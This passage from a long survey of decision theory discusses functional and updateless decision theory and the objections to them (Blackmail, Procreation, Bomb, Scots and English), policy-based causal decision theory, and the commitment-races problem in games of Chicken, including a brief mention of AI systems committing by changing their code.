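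Parfit would have agreed that she should make herself someone who refuses if she can, but he denied that this makes refusing rational. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. They admit that this argument depends on a simpler one, that people who follow FDT get more of what they want. They say it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children for the children's own good. Parfit had already replied to Gauthier that a belief's being useful is no evidence that it is true, and nothing in the 2017 paper would have forced him to change his mind.

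They claim this advantage only for "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except how she behaves in the problem at hand. This excludes cases like Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, which penalizes people for what they would do in another problem. They have no formal definition of fairness and explain in a footnote why one is hard to find. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on how people act, but the FDT agent is always punished, while others may not be.

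### A simulated population

Topper calls the FDT agent's ability to do without precommitments "costless commitment" and tested its value in a simulation. A population of 10,000 agents was split equally among defectors, cooperators and followers of FDT. The defectors stood for causalists, who always defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. In each generation, the program paired agents at random 100 times to play the dilemma with payoffs of 7, 4, 10 and 1. Before each game, each player saw a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. The program then copied 1% of agents, choosing high scorers more often, and removed 1%, choosing low scorers more often. It also changed 0.1% to a random type.

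With these numbers, a follower of FDT cooperates only when the signal identifies the other player as another follower. In the first generation her expected score per game is 6.8, compared with 6.1 for a defector and 3.1 for a cooperator. FDT generally took over, even when most of the population began as defectors, though it then needed random changes of type to get started. When the signal was right about 60% of the time or less, followers of FDT always defected and did no better than causalists. They began to take over when it was right around 65% of the time.

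Topper also ran the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with 3,000 agents, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. FDT spread so fast that after 200 generations it made no difference whether the population had started with any FDT agents. When Topper drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs.

The result follows largely from the simulation's design. Agents who cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else will do well whenever they can recognize one another. A simple rule of cooperating with anyone who sends the right signal would score as well as FDT's formula. Topper did not include impostors who send the FDT signal and then defect. The simulation does show that the advantage persists when the signal is fairly unreliable, but two-boxers had already conceded that people with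 the right dispositions get rich.

### If the computation had come out differently

Like Dai's updateless agent, an FDT agent has to ask what would happen if her procedure gave an output that it mathematically can't give. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a good account of such suppositions. Their formula also takes the graph G of subjunctive dependence as given. Pearl has shown how to work out a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence.

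The agent cannot avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if she used a different procedure. The Predictor forecasts the output of the procedure she actually uses. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, she must therefore imagine that the Predictor treats her actual procedure as if it behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical and not a reason to reject the theory. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. They also point out that causalists face a similar problem, because an agent in a deterministic world can perform only one act but still has to imagine performing the others. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that FDT agents are deluded about what they control. However, a person can describe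 an act that the past and the laws of nature rule out without contradiction, but can't do the same for a different output from a fixed function.

The theory also needs to say when two procedures are alike enough for one to vary with the other. The answer is easy for an exact copy, but most predictors would have only an approximation of the agent. Levinstein and Soares leave this question for later work, though one of their examples, taken from Joyce, shows how much depends on it. A citizen is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake, so that they miss and the despot takes revenge. Shooting is worth −30 to someone with the lesion and 10 to someone without it, and not shooting is worth 0. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, compared with 10% of the rest.

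A lesion can't alter the output of a mathematical function, so it must act on people by some other route. Levinstein and Soares suppose that some people shoot or hold back automatically, whatever FDT recommends. The rest do what FDT recommends, and they are no more or less likely than anyone else to have the lesion. For them shooting is worth

0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

so they should shoot. Yet on Joyce's original figures two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, and shooters average about −16.7. Levinstein and Soares reply that if shooters do worse on average, this is because of factors outside FDT's control. Lewis defended two-boxers in much the same way, by saying that they never had a chance at the million. Whether the reply works better here depends on which of the processes that move a person to act count as her decision procedure.

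### Two separate questions

The disputes about these cases conflate two questions. The first is whether an agent should judge her options by what they are evidence for or by what they cause. The second is whether she should first update on what she has observed. Either answer to the first question is compatible with either answer to the second, so EDT and CDT each have updateful and updateless versions.

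*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates the two questions formally and adds a third answer to the first question. In a mechanised graph, each variable has a companion node for the mechanism that determines it, and the mechanism behind an act is the agent's decision rule, or policy. An updateful agent evaluates her act given her observation, while an updateless agent evaluates her decision rule without taking the observation into account.

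The third answer relies on a different notion of causality. Suppose two agents run the same source code. If an engineer tampers with how the code compiles on one machine, only that agent changes. This is an ordinary physical intervention. A "logical" intervention supposes that the code compiles differently wherever it runs, so both agents change. On this analysis, FDT is an updateless version of CDT that uses logical interventions.

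| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, all three updateless theories recommend taking one box and all three updateful ones recommend taking both, whichever notion of causality they use. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the recommendation depends on the notion of causality and not on whether the theory is updateless. Updateless CDT comes close to what a causalist would have committed to in advance, and it differs from FDT in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Updateless CDT's verdict in the closed-box problem assumes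 that the agent's decision rule causally influences the forecast, which is impossible if the Predictor made the forecast before she was born.

Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in every column. It would also refuse to pay in XOR blackmail, because the policy of paying is no evidence about termites until the letter arrives. It needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, not impossible suppositions. According to the same paper, it seems to differ from FDT only in problems of doubtful coherence, such as the smoking lesion, and is probably an adequate substitute. If this is right, much of FDT's appeal doesn't depend on its unfinished account of impossible suppositions.

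Dai's UDT is hard to place in the table. He intended it to be evidential, yet it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion, and neither UDT nor FDT has a full formal definition. The paper's preferred reading is that the two theories use the same notion of dependence. Partly for this reason, "FDT" can now mean either the theory in the 2017 paper or a family of theories that includes UDT and timeless decision theory. Even the 2017 paper contains two versions. The formula above selects an act for the present observation, but the paper states a preference for a version that selects a whole policy, which matters when several agents have to coordinate, as Dai's numbered copies did.

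### Policy-based causal decision theory

If the physical notion of causality is the one that science can investigate, a causalist may prefer to keep it and change only what she evaluates. Barnett takes this approach in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis that proposes "policy-based causal decision theory". Barnett thinks that CDT has the right idea of dependence but goes wrong in Newcomb-like problems because it treats predictors and simulations of the agent as irrelevant. These respond to what the agent would do in a given situation, so Barnett's theory evaluates her policy. It also does not condition on what she has observed during her lifetime. Barnett grants that this is counterintuitive, but argues that it becomes an advantage when she needs to give assurances that others can rely on, as Gauthier's farmer did.

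Barnett's theory shares its central idea with updateless CDT. Its advantage over FDT is that an agent can learn a graph of ordinary causes from evidence. But a policy that is an ordinary cause must exist at some place and time, and Barnett devotes part of the thesis to when it exists. If it exists only within one agent's life, it comes too late to influence a forecast made before her birth, and it does not influence a twin who independently came to reason as she does. To cover those cases, the policy would have to exist before the forecast and before both twins, and it is then hard to see how it could be an ordinary cause that belongs to her.

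## Bomb and the other counterexamples to functional decision theory, 2018 to 2026

Barnett tried to keep the benefits of FDT while relying only on ordinary causes, but other philosophers objected to the theory's advice. Wolfgang Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it after he asked for major revisions. He published his criticisms in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In 2019, William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* described a case called Bomb, in which an agent who follows FDT chooses to burn to death when she could survive by paying $100.

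### A dollar for the blackmailer

Suppose a blackmailer offers to keep quiet, for a single payment of $1, about an indiscretion that would ruin his victim. He is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. The victim is certain she will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, because blackmailers rarely approach people who would refuse. But this blackmailer has already approached her, and refusing now can't change that.

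Yudkowsky and Soares had used a similar case with a larger demand, in which the blackmailer wants $1,000 and exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000. One of Schwarz's readers pointed out in 2022 that FDT may recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if he asks for little enough. FDT recommends refusing the $1,000 demand if he misjudges fewer than one refuser in a thousand, but if he wants only $1, the limit falls to about one in a million. Schwarz answered that some blackmailers could be that reliable, and that FDT would then recommend accepting ruin to save a dollar. He is right, but the case is more unusual than it first appears, because the blackmailer must be so reliable.

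He admitted he could not prove his verdict from premises that both sides accept. He also doubted that the success of FDT agents could prove the opposing verdict, because which agents do better depends on whom one compares. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, but refusers may do better in the whole population because fewer of them are blackmailed.

An engineer who wanted the second advantage could get it without FDT by changing what the agent cares about. If the agent is so proud that she would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit, CDT recommends refusing. The same method works for twin prisoners. In Schwarz's version, each gets 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves 10. If a prisoner minds her twin's years as much as her own, staying silent gives a total of 2 years instead of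 10 when the twin is silent, and the total is 10 either way when the twin confesses. Her feelings have the same effect as a commitment, and she has no reason to regret acting on them later. But this does not help an agent who lacks such feelings, and it would not make a causalist take one box in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks almost never arises in real life.

### Procreation

In Schwarz's other case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them.

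To see how this works, let a happy life be worth 10, a miserable one 1 and non-existence 0. If p is the probability that the father did whatever FDT recommends, the two recommendations are worth

have children: p × 1

stay childless: (1 − p) × 10

and having children is better when p is more than about 0.91. Yet the man already exists. A causalist with the same father would stay childless and be happy.

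The blackmail victim could at least have benefited from being known as someone who refuses, but no trait of the son's could have helped him in this way, because his father made no prediction about him. Any commitment by the son would also have come too late. Under FDT, he considers what would have happened if the theory had recommended something different to everyone.

Heighn replied in *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1* that the problem is unfair. Heighn assumes that fathers and sons always follow the same theory, so a causalist's father would also have been a causalist and would have had no children. Only followers of FDT would then exist. But in Schwarz's story the father followed FDT whichever theory the son follows. The objection is more plausible there, because the son's prospects depend on whether he shares his father's theory as well as on what he does. This may be a reason to exclude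 the case when comparing how well the theories perform, but it doesn't make FDT's advice any better for the son.

Another reader objected that the story requires an endless series of ancestors if every father in the line faced the same choice. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to believe that his father faced the choice.

A reader also supplied a case in which Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, then asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that before paying, she worked out what FDT would tell him to do if she asked. She concluded that it would tell him to return the $9, and this amused her so much that she paid the full $20. Otherwise she would have paid only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9 and keeps $11, because he calculates that he would otherwise have had $10. Alice based her payment on FDT's advice regardless of which theory Fred followed,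 so a causalist in his place would also receive $20 and would keep all of it.

### Bomb

MacAskill wanted an example in which the agent has no uncertainty. He proposed the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and her payoff from each act should choose the act with the highest payoff.

In Bomb, an agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she must pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict which box she would take. It put the bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right, and put nothing there if it predicted that she would take Left. It is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has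 a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as this death. Given what she sees, the acts are worth

Left: −D

Right: −100

Both CDT and EDT therefore recommend Right. FDT asks how the predictor's simulation would have gone if her decision procedure had a different output. If she is someone who takes Left, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and left the box empty. Before the prediction, the two policies are worth

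take Left: −D × 10⁻²⁴

take Right: −100

If her life is valued at $10,000,000, the policy of taking Left costs her a tiny fraction of a cent on average. Heighn notes that FDT recommends Left unless D, the dollar value of her life, is more than $100 trillion trillion.

This ratio depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor erred once in a million cases, an agent who valued her life at more than $100,000,000 would take Right under FDT as well. MacAskill's extremely low error rate therefore makes the theories disagree for anyone with ordinary preferences.

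### The trillion trillion other cases

Defenders of FDT point out that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, compared the objection to criticizing a gambler for losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor. An editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus* compared the objection to calling passengers fools because their plane crashed.

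These comparisons leave something out. The gambler has already placed his bet and the passengers have already boarded, but the agent can still take Right. The same editor had a closer comparison. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1. Whoever loses can refuse to pay, but the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would have paid too. Then

would pay after losing: 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.50

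would refuse after losing: 0

Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should refuse to pay once she has lost, and Parfit's traveller should keep his money once he is home. Anyone who thinks paying is rational in either case must reject the principle as MacAskill states it.

However, they need not accept Left. On Gauthier's revised test, an agent should not carry out an intention if doing so leaves her worse off than if she had never formed it. The traveller passes the test because he is safely home. The agent in Bomb fails it because she would burn to death when she could have lost $100 instead. But the test also forbids paying the $1 after losing the bet, so an agent who follows it gives up the profitable bet. Someone who wants to pay the dollar but not burn to death needs a rule that treats the size of the loss differently, and neither Gauthier nor FDT provides one.

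One of MacAskill's readers suspected that the horror of the outcome was distorting people's judgement. Most people would not press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, though by ordinary standards the risk is negligible. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. With an error rate of 1%, always taking Left costs $10 on average, and always taking Right costs about $100. An FDT agent who sees the fine in Left therefore pays $1,000 instead of $100. This seems much less crazy than choosing to burn to death, but a causalist will still think that she has wasted $900.

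The defence also depends on the bad outcome being rare. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, offers a case in which it is common. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor with an accuracy of 99.9% forecasts whether the agent, thirty years after waking, would painfully cut off her own leg for no further benefit. It wakes her only if it predicts that she would. If being awake is worth 1,000 to her and losing the leg costs 100, then

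would cut: 0.999 × (1,000 − 100) = 899.1

would not cut: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1

FDT tells her to cut off the leg, and 999 out of 1,000 people who would do so wake up and face that choice, so a defender of FDT can't dismiss the situation as a freak accident. But the case has the same structure as the traveller's, with a leg in place of the driver's reward, and those who cut off the leg are much better off than if they had never woken. It is therefore a harder case for anyone who thinks the traveller should pay, but it adds no new reason to think he shouldn't.

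An earlier debate concerned a similar case, in which a predictor decides whether to create someone. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid granted that some kinds of agent do better on average, but argued that decision theory is about what it is rational to do. Heighn replied in *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #3* that decision theory is about what kind of agent to be. Parfit and Gauthier had the same disagreement. Heighn added that the agent's decision procedure also runs in the predictor's head, where a decision not to cut would prevent her from existing.

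### What the simulation saw

Other readers thought Bomb was underspecified because MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it, and the predictor would have concluded that it should leave the real box empty. The prediction would then not depend on what the real agent does on seeing a bomb, so an updateless agent who sees one would take Right, and the counterexample would fail.

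The Bomb case works only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too. The case is ambiguous on this point, but that is easy to fix. A version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* has the predictor forecast what the agent would do if it saw a bomb.

If the simulated agent sees the same thing as the real one, a different reply is that the agent may be the simulation. Suppose she would take Left. The simulated agent always sees a bomb, but the real one sees it only if the predictor errs, so if she sees a bomb, the odds are about a trillion trillion to one that she is simulated. By taking Left, she saves the real agent $100. If she would take Right, both agents see the bomb, and she should consider herself equally likely to be either.

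This is a good reason to take Left only if she cares about the real agent. A commenter in the same thread as Demski described someone who cares only about herself, whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, she will cease to exist once she has chosen, so her choice can't benefit her, and if she is real, Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right, even though before she opened her eyes she would have bound herself to take Left. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world and not to the agent's place in them. The commenter thought this was a problem for using UDT to advise people, but not for using it to design an AI, which need not be selfish in this way.

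Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about self-interest. He also stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent knows she isn't one. This stipulation is less convincing, because an accurate simulation would reach the same conclusion about itself. A simpler way to avoid the reply is to suppose that the predictor uses a reliable method other than simulation. FDT would still recommend Left if the prediction depended on her decision procedure in the right way, so the possibility that she is a simulation can't be the main reason FDT recommends it.

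A similar reply to the Blackmail case is that a victim who refuses is probably a hypothetical version of herself. Schwarz answered that he knows he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

### Scots and English

FDT tells an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem when the Predictor models her reasoning. MacAskill objected that most predictors would not need to model it. For example, Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the Predictor might know only where the agent comes from. FDT then recommends two-boxing, so in his view it gives the wrong answer most of the time in the very case that motivated it.

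Many defenders accept the verdict but deny that it is a mistake. A Scot who takes both boxes will still find the million, since her choice does not make her English. Levinstein and Soares had reached the same conclusion about a Predictor who goes by eye colour. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence from August 2025, treats the prediction's dependence on the agent's decision procedure as an assumption of Newcomb's problem and derives one-boxing from it.

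This answer weakens the argument from success, however. Suppose equal numbers of Scots and English people play, 90% of the Scots and 10% of the English take one box, and the Predictor fills the second box for every Scot. The average winnings are

one-boxers: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

two-boxers: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

The one-boxers can ask a follower of FDT why she isn't rich. She has to answer that they are rich because most of them are Scottish, and that taking one box would not have made her rich. Lewis gave a similar answer for causalists in the original problem. FDT's defenders can still say that the two cases differ in what depends on the agent's reasoning, but average winnings alone don't show that this is the difference that matters.

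Demski partly sympathized with the objection and thought FDT might two-box more often than it should. He suggested that national habits could depend partly on shared reasoning. If 10% of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale they all heard as children, and the tale also influenced the agent, then supposing that she takes one box might involve supposing that they do too. The effect could still be too small to change the Predictor's forecast.

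### A jump between two verdicts

There seems to be no sharp line between a mere correlate and a Predictor. MacAskill imagines a physical process, like the smoking lesion, that makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to appear in the second box. FDT recommends two-boxing. He then adds an agent who examines the process and puts the money in the box if she sees that the process will produce a one-boxer. He expects FDT's followers to recommend one-boxing in this version, though it is hard to see why adding the agent should matter.

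The editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus* replied that it need not matter. The second agent has learned about the process, which does not depend on the first agent's decision, so FDT recommends two-boxing either way. This answers the example as stated, but MacAskill also imagines gradually changing the process until it becomes a Predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would make two-boxing the wrong choice.

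Several readers replied that good decisions often change abruptly. If one hotel gradually raises its price, there will be a point at which a traveller switches to another. In that example, though, the two hotels are equally good at the point where she switches, so a small mistake hardly matters. Whether FDT works like this depends on whether dependence comes in degrees. Suppose the agent gives probability d to the Predictor's forecast following the output of her decision procedure, and thinks that otherwise the forecast is fixed. One-boxing is better when

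1,000,000d > 1,000

or d > 0.001. If d rises gradually, the advantage of one-boxing also rises gradually from −$1,000 to $999,000, and the options are equally good where the verdict changes.

This is a good answer for an agent who is uncertain what kind of predictor she faces. But if she knows all the physical facts and each process either depends on her procedure or doesn't, the advantage could still jump by $1,000,000 in a single step. Demski points out that CDT can also give very different advice in very similar situations, because a small physical change can alter what causes what. A causalist at least has established methods for finding where that change occurs.

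### Evaluating acts and people separately

MacAskill thought that Yudkowsky and Soares, in claiming that FDT earns the most, had confused what makes an act right with what procedure people should use to choose their acts. Similarly, checkmate decides who wins a chess game, but a player who wants to win also needs practical rules, such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are accounts of what makes an act right. If FDT is a good theory because people who use it get more over their lives, it is a procedure for choosing acts.

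However, the best procedure depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, parents should hope their children followed something else. No human brain could carry out the full calculations of any of these theories, so the best procedure for people would consist mostly of rough rules.

MacAskill therefore proposed "global" expected utility theory, on which the right act is the one with the highest expected utility, and likewise for dispositions, rules and procedures. In global CDT, which uses causal expected utility, an agent can be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be someone who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what she is like or because she will play again. The same applies to blackmail and to the traveller in the desert. MacAskill describes these as cases where a rational disposition leads to an irrational act, and rejects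 the term "rational irrationality" because nothing is both rational and irrational.

Global CDT explains much of what makes FDT attractive without recommending that anyone take the bomb. But it can recommend a disposition only if having it causes something good. In Bomb the predictor is long dead, and if it made its prediction before the agent was born, her disposition could not have influenced that prediction. Global CDT then recommends both taking Right and being someone who takes Right. On global CDT, there is also no benefit in being a cooperator when a twin has independently come to reason the same way. People who follow global CDT therefore miss the gains that FDT is supposed to bring in those cases.

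Demski objected that agents using CDT or EDT would often choose a different procedure for later problems, whereas agents using FDT would choose FDT. He thinks that the best procedure should lead to the best policy, and the best policy to the best acts. Global CDT gives up that connection. A traveller who accepts global CDT has to become someone who will pay while believing that paying is irrational, and Kavka thought that people could not form such an intention at will.

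### Newcomb's Revenge

In 2022, Schwarz returned to the claim that FDT agents do better with a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. FDT's defenders can dismiss the case as unfair.

Schwarz thinks that the original is no fairer. In both cases the demon looks for a disposition and gives a million to those who have it, and the money is in place or not before they choose. Under FDT the cases differ, because what the agent does in the original affects the forecast, while nothing she does in the Revenge affects what the demon looked for. But this difference matters only to someone who already accepts FDT's idea of dependence. Each theory's defenders can define fair problems so that their own theory wins. As Schwarz had argued in 2018, a causalist will say that the contents of the box are outside her control in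 the original too, and an evidentialist will judge success by what her choice is evidence for.

### The exchange of 2026

Bentham's Bulldog published his critique of FDT in June 2026. He says he knows of no academic decision theorist who accepts FDT, not even Levinstein, who co-wrote a paper defending it. He thinks Bomb is a strong counterexample, but his main complaint is that FDT gives no definite advice.

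He begins with a Predictor who uses a program that resembles the agent's but isn't a copy. Applying FDT requires knowing whether the Predictor's program would have given a different output if the agent's had. Both outputs are mathematical facts that couldn't have been different, and he sees no way to determine how changing one would affect the other. The obvious substitute is to ask what the agent would expect the Predictor's program to do if she learned that her own takes one box. But this makes the theory a form of updateless EDT, which would recommend one-boxing even if the Predictor only checked for a gene that two-boxers tend to have.

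One could exclude the gene, which isn't a program, by counting only what the agent's output indicates about other programs. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a case in which a program checks people for the smoking lesion and damages the health of those who have it. Smoking would then be evidence about what a program does, and the theory would tell the agent not to smoke. Anyone content with updateless EDT can accept these results, but Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory that avoids them.

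He also repeats MacAskill's argument about two calculators, one of which is foreign and shows a minus sign exactly when the other doesn't. They compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same function if its meaning is reversed abroad. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which function a physical object computes until someone interprets its outputs. With enough freedom of interpretation, part of the American economy might count as computing the agent's decision procedure, and under FDT she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

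A reply appeared within days. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026) concedes that FDT is badly defined and proposes a substitute with four steps:

1. The agent works out what CDT recommends and how much she can expect from it.
2. She looks for processes in the world that match her own decision process once she relabels their inputs and outputs.
3. For each likely match, she finds the policy that would be best if the other process followed it too. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and uses the causal calculation for the remaining probability.
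4. She adopts the best such policy if it beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

The calculators match because their answers differ only in sign. The agent can ignore the economy unless someone finds a match between it and her own reasoning that she could use to her advantage. To check for a match, she can compare source code or compare a process's answers with hers on many inputs. A gene fails this test because nobody has seen it vary with what a person decides, so she takes both boxes. A faithful simulation of her passes, so she takes one box. An agent clever enough to tell whether she was in the simulation would take one box there and both in reality.

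This makes the theory usable in simple cases and explains why its advice changes as the Predictor improves. It is less clear whether this answers Bentham's Bulldog's objection about programs that only resemble the agent's. Tests can show that two processes have agreed so far, but the agent still has to judge whether one would change if the other did, in a choice that neither has made yet. The proposal leaves this to ordinary human judgement and allows for different choices by people who judge differently.

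*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. He loses something if he attacks and the company refuses, so he attacks only if he predicts that it will pay. A company that always refuses will almost never be attacked, but it will lose its data if a criminal misjudges it. People already recognize this loss as the downside of a policy of refusing, and the comparison suggests seeing the bomb the same way. The paper says that critics of FDT judge the choice within the branch where the bomb is present, while defenders judge the policy as a whole.

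The ransomware comparison gives the predictor a motive that it lacks in MacAskill's story. A company that refuses to pay after an attack may also deter the next criminal, but the agent in Bomb is the last person in the universe and has nobody to deter. Without that benefit, the company has to decide whether to lose its data for a policy that has already failed to protect it. The ransomware case makes it easier to see why someone would want to be committed to refusing, but a causalist can agree with that and still pay the $100 in Bomb.

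## What an early commitment can get wrong, 2019 to 2024

A policy of refusing to pay blackmailers protects an agent only from those who respond to it. If a blackmailer has committed to carrying out his threat whatever she does, she suffers the harm and her policy does not help her. The Predictors in the standard problems make no such commitments. Starting in 2019, writers on LessWrong asked what happens when both sides can commit, and what an agent should do about a commitment she made before she understood her situation.

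### A game of Chicken

Alice and Bob are driving straight at each other. Each can swerve or dare, which means driving on. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is far worse for both than swerving. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees her do it. He can now get −1 by swerving or −10 by daring, so he swerves and she gets 0. If he throws his out first, she swerves and gets −1. But if each throws out their wheel before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

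Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can get caught in commitment races. Such agents ignore how their options came about. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they will give in to a credible threat even if someone made it only to exploit them. Concern for reputation often restrains them, since giving in can invite more threats, as when a child who hands over his lunch money is bullied again. But that concern may not restrain them when the stakes are high enough.

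Neither driver has to be reckless for this to end badly. Suppose Alice expects that if she waits, Bob will commit and leave her with −1. Let c be the probability that he commits to daring without learning what she has done. If she commits now, she gets −10 with probability c and otherwise 0, so committing is better when

−10c > −1

or c < 0.1. If Bob also puts the chance below 10%, he commits too, and they crash.

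Who is first in such a race depends on how much each agent has learned about the other before committing, not on clock time. An agent who thinks for longer could choose a better commitment, but she may discover in the meantime that someone else's commitment has left her only the worse option. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players do better the longer they both keep playing, but each gains by stopping just before the other.

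His main concern was with AI systems, which might bind themselves simply by changing their code. In his example, two of them commit to punishing bullies severely but disagree about what bullying is. One counts any demand that exceeds the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand that exceeds the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard rules for dividing a benefit, but they can give different results. Suppose the parties have $100 to divide and one of them has no use for more than $50. Nash's rule maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of the most it could have had, so the first gets about $33 and the second about $67. If each party has committed to the rule that favours it, they will end up in a fight that neither wanted.

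Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem is serious. He recalled a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and imagined how badly this would have gone if she had been able to commit to it. When he first heard about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad he had not been able to bind himself.

Proposed solutions have not lasted well. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, suggested that agents avoid simulating each other until they have committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and now claimed only that the scheme might stop a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

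### Updateless drivers

An updateless agent can commit to daring without throwing out her steering wheel. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) show this in *Open-minded updatelessness* by replacing Bob with a perfect predictor of Alice's policy. He moves first, choosing whatever is best for him given that policy, and she sees his move before making her own. If she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares and she gets −1. If she would dare whatever he did, he swerves and she gets 0. Always daring is therefore the better policy by her prior, so an updateless Alice follows it. If she instead updated on his move, she would swerve once he had dared, so he would dare.

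This advantage gives agents a reason to become updateless as early as possible. Kokotajlo describes this as making a whole set of commitments at once. If Alice and Bob are both updateless, and each has a prior that the other will probably give way, both will drive straight on even after seeing the other car approach. They no longer need to race to commit, but each still has an incentive to settle on a policy before learning about the other.

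An agent can also learn about someone by thinking. If Alice works out from game theory that Bob is going to dare, she will want to swerve, and Bob may have counted on that. This gives her a reason to stop thinking before she reaches that conclusion. She could avoid the difficulty by being updateless about logic as well as her observations, but nobody has found a satisfactory prior for that. Wei Dai included this among his complaints about his own theory in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), writing that commitment races extend into "logical time", the order in which agents work things out about each other.

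One of Dai's readers argued that no decision theory could do best against every opponent. In the game of chicken, any sensible theory will swerve for a rock that always goes straight. When two followers of an ideal theory meet, symmetry requires something like tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each of them −0.5 on average. The rock does better against a follower of the ideal theory, getting 0, although two rocks would crash.

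### A possibility she had not thought of

Alice's policy of always daring works only if the predictor responds to it. Macé and colleagues add a "crazy" predictor who dares whatever her policy is. He need not be irrational, since he might have unusual preferences or have made a commitment of his own. If p is the probability that Alice gives to facing him, her two main policies are worth

always dare: −10p

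swerve if he dares: −1

She should swerve if p is more than 0.1. But suppose the crazy predictor has never occurred to her, so she has given him no probability at all, not even a low one. Under her prior, the best policy is then always to dare, and she expects the predictor to swerve. She realises that a crazy predictor is possible only after he dares.

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and drives on. Macé and colleagues propose that Alice should be open-minded instead. She would ask what probability she should have given to the crazy predictor at the start, had she thought of him, and then adopt the best policy under that revised prior. If she settles on an equal chance of each predictor, daring has an expected value of −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

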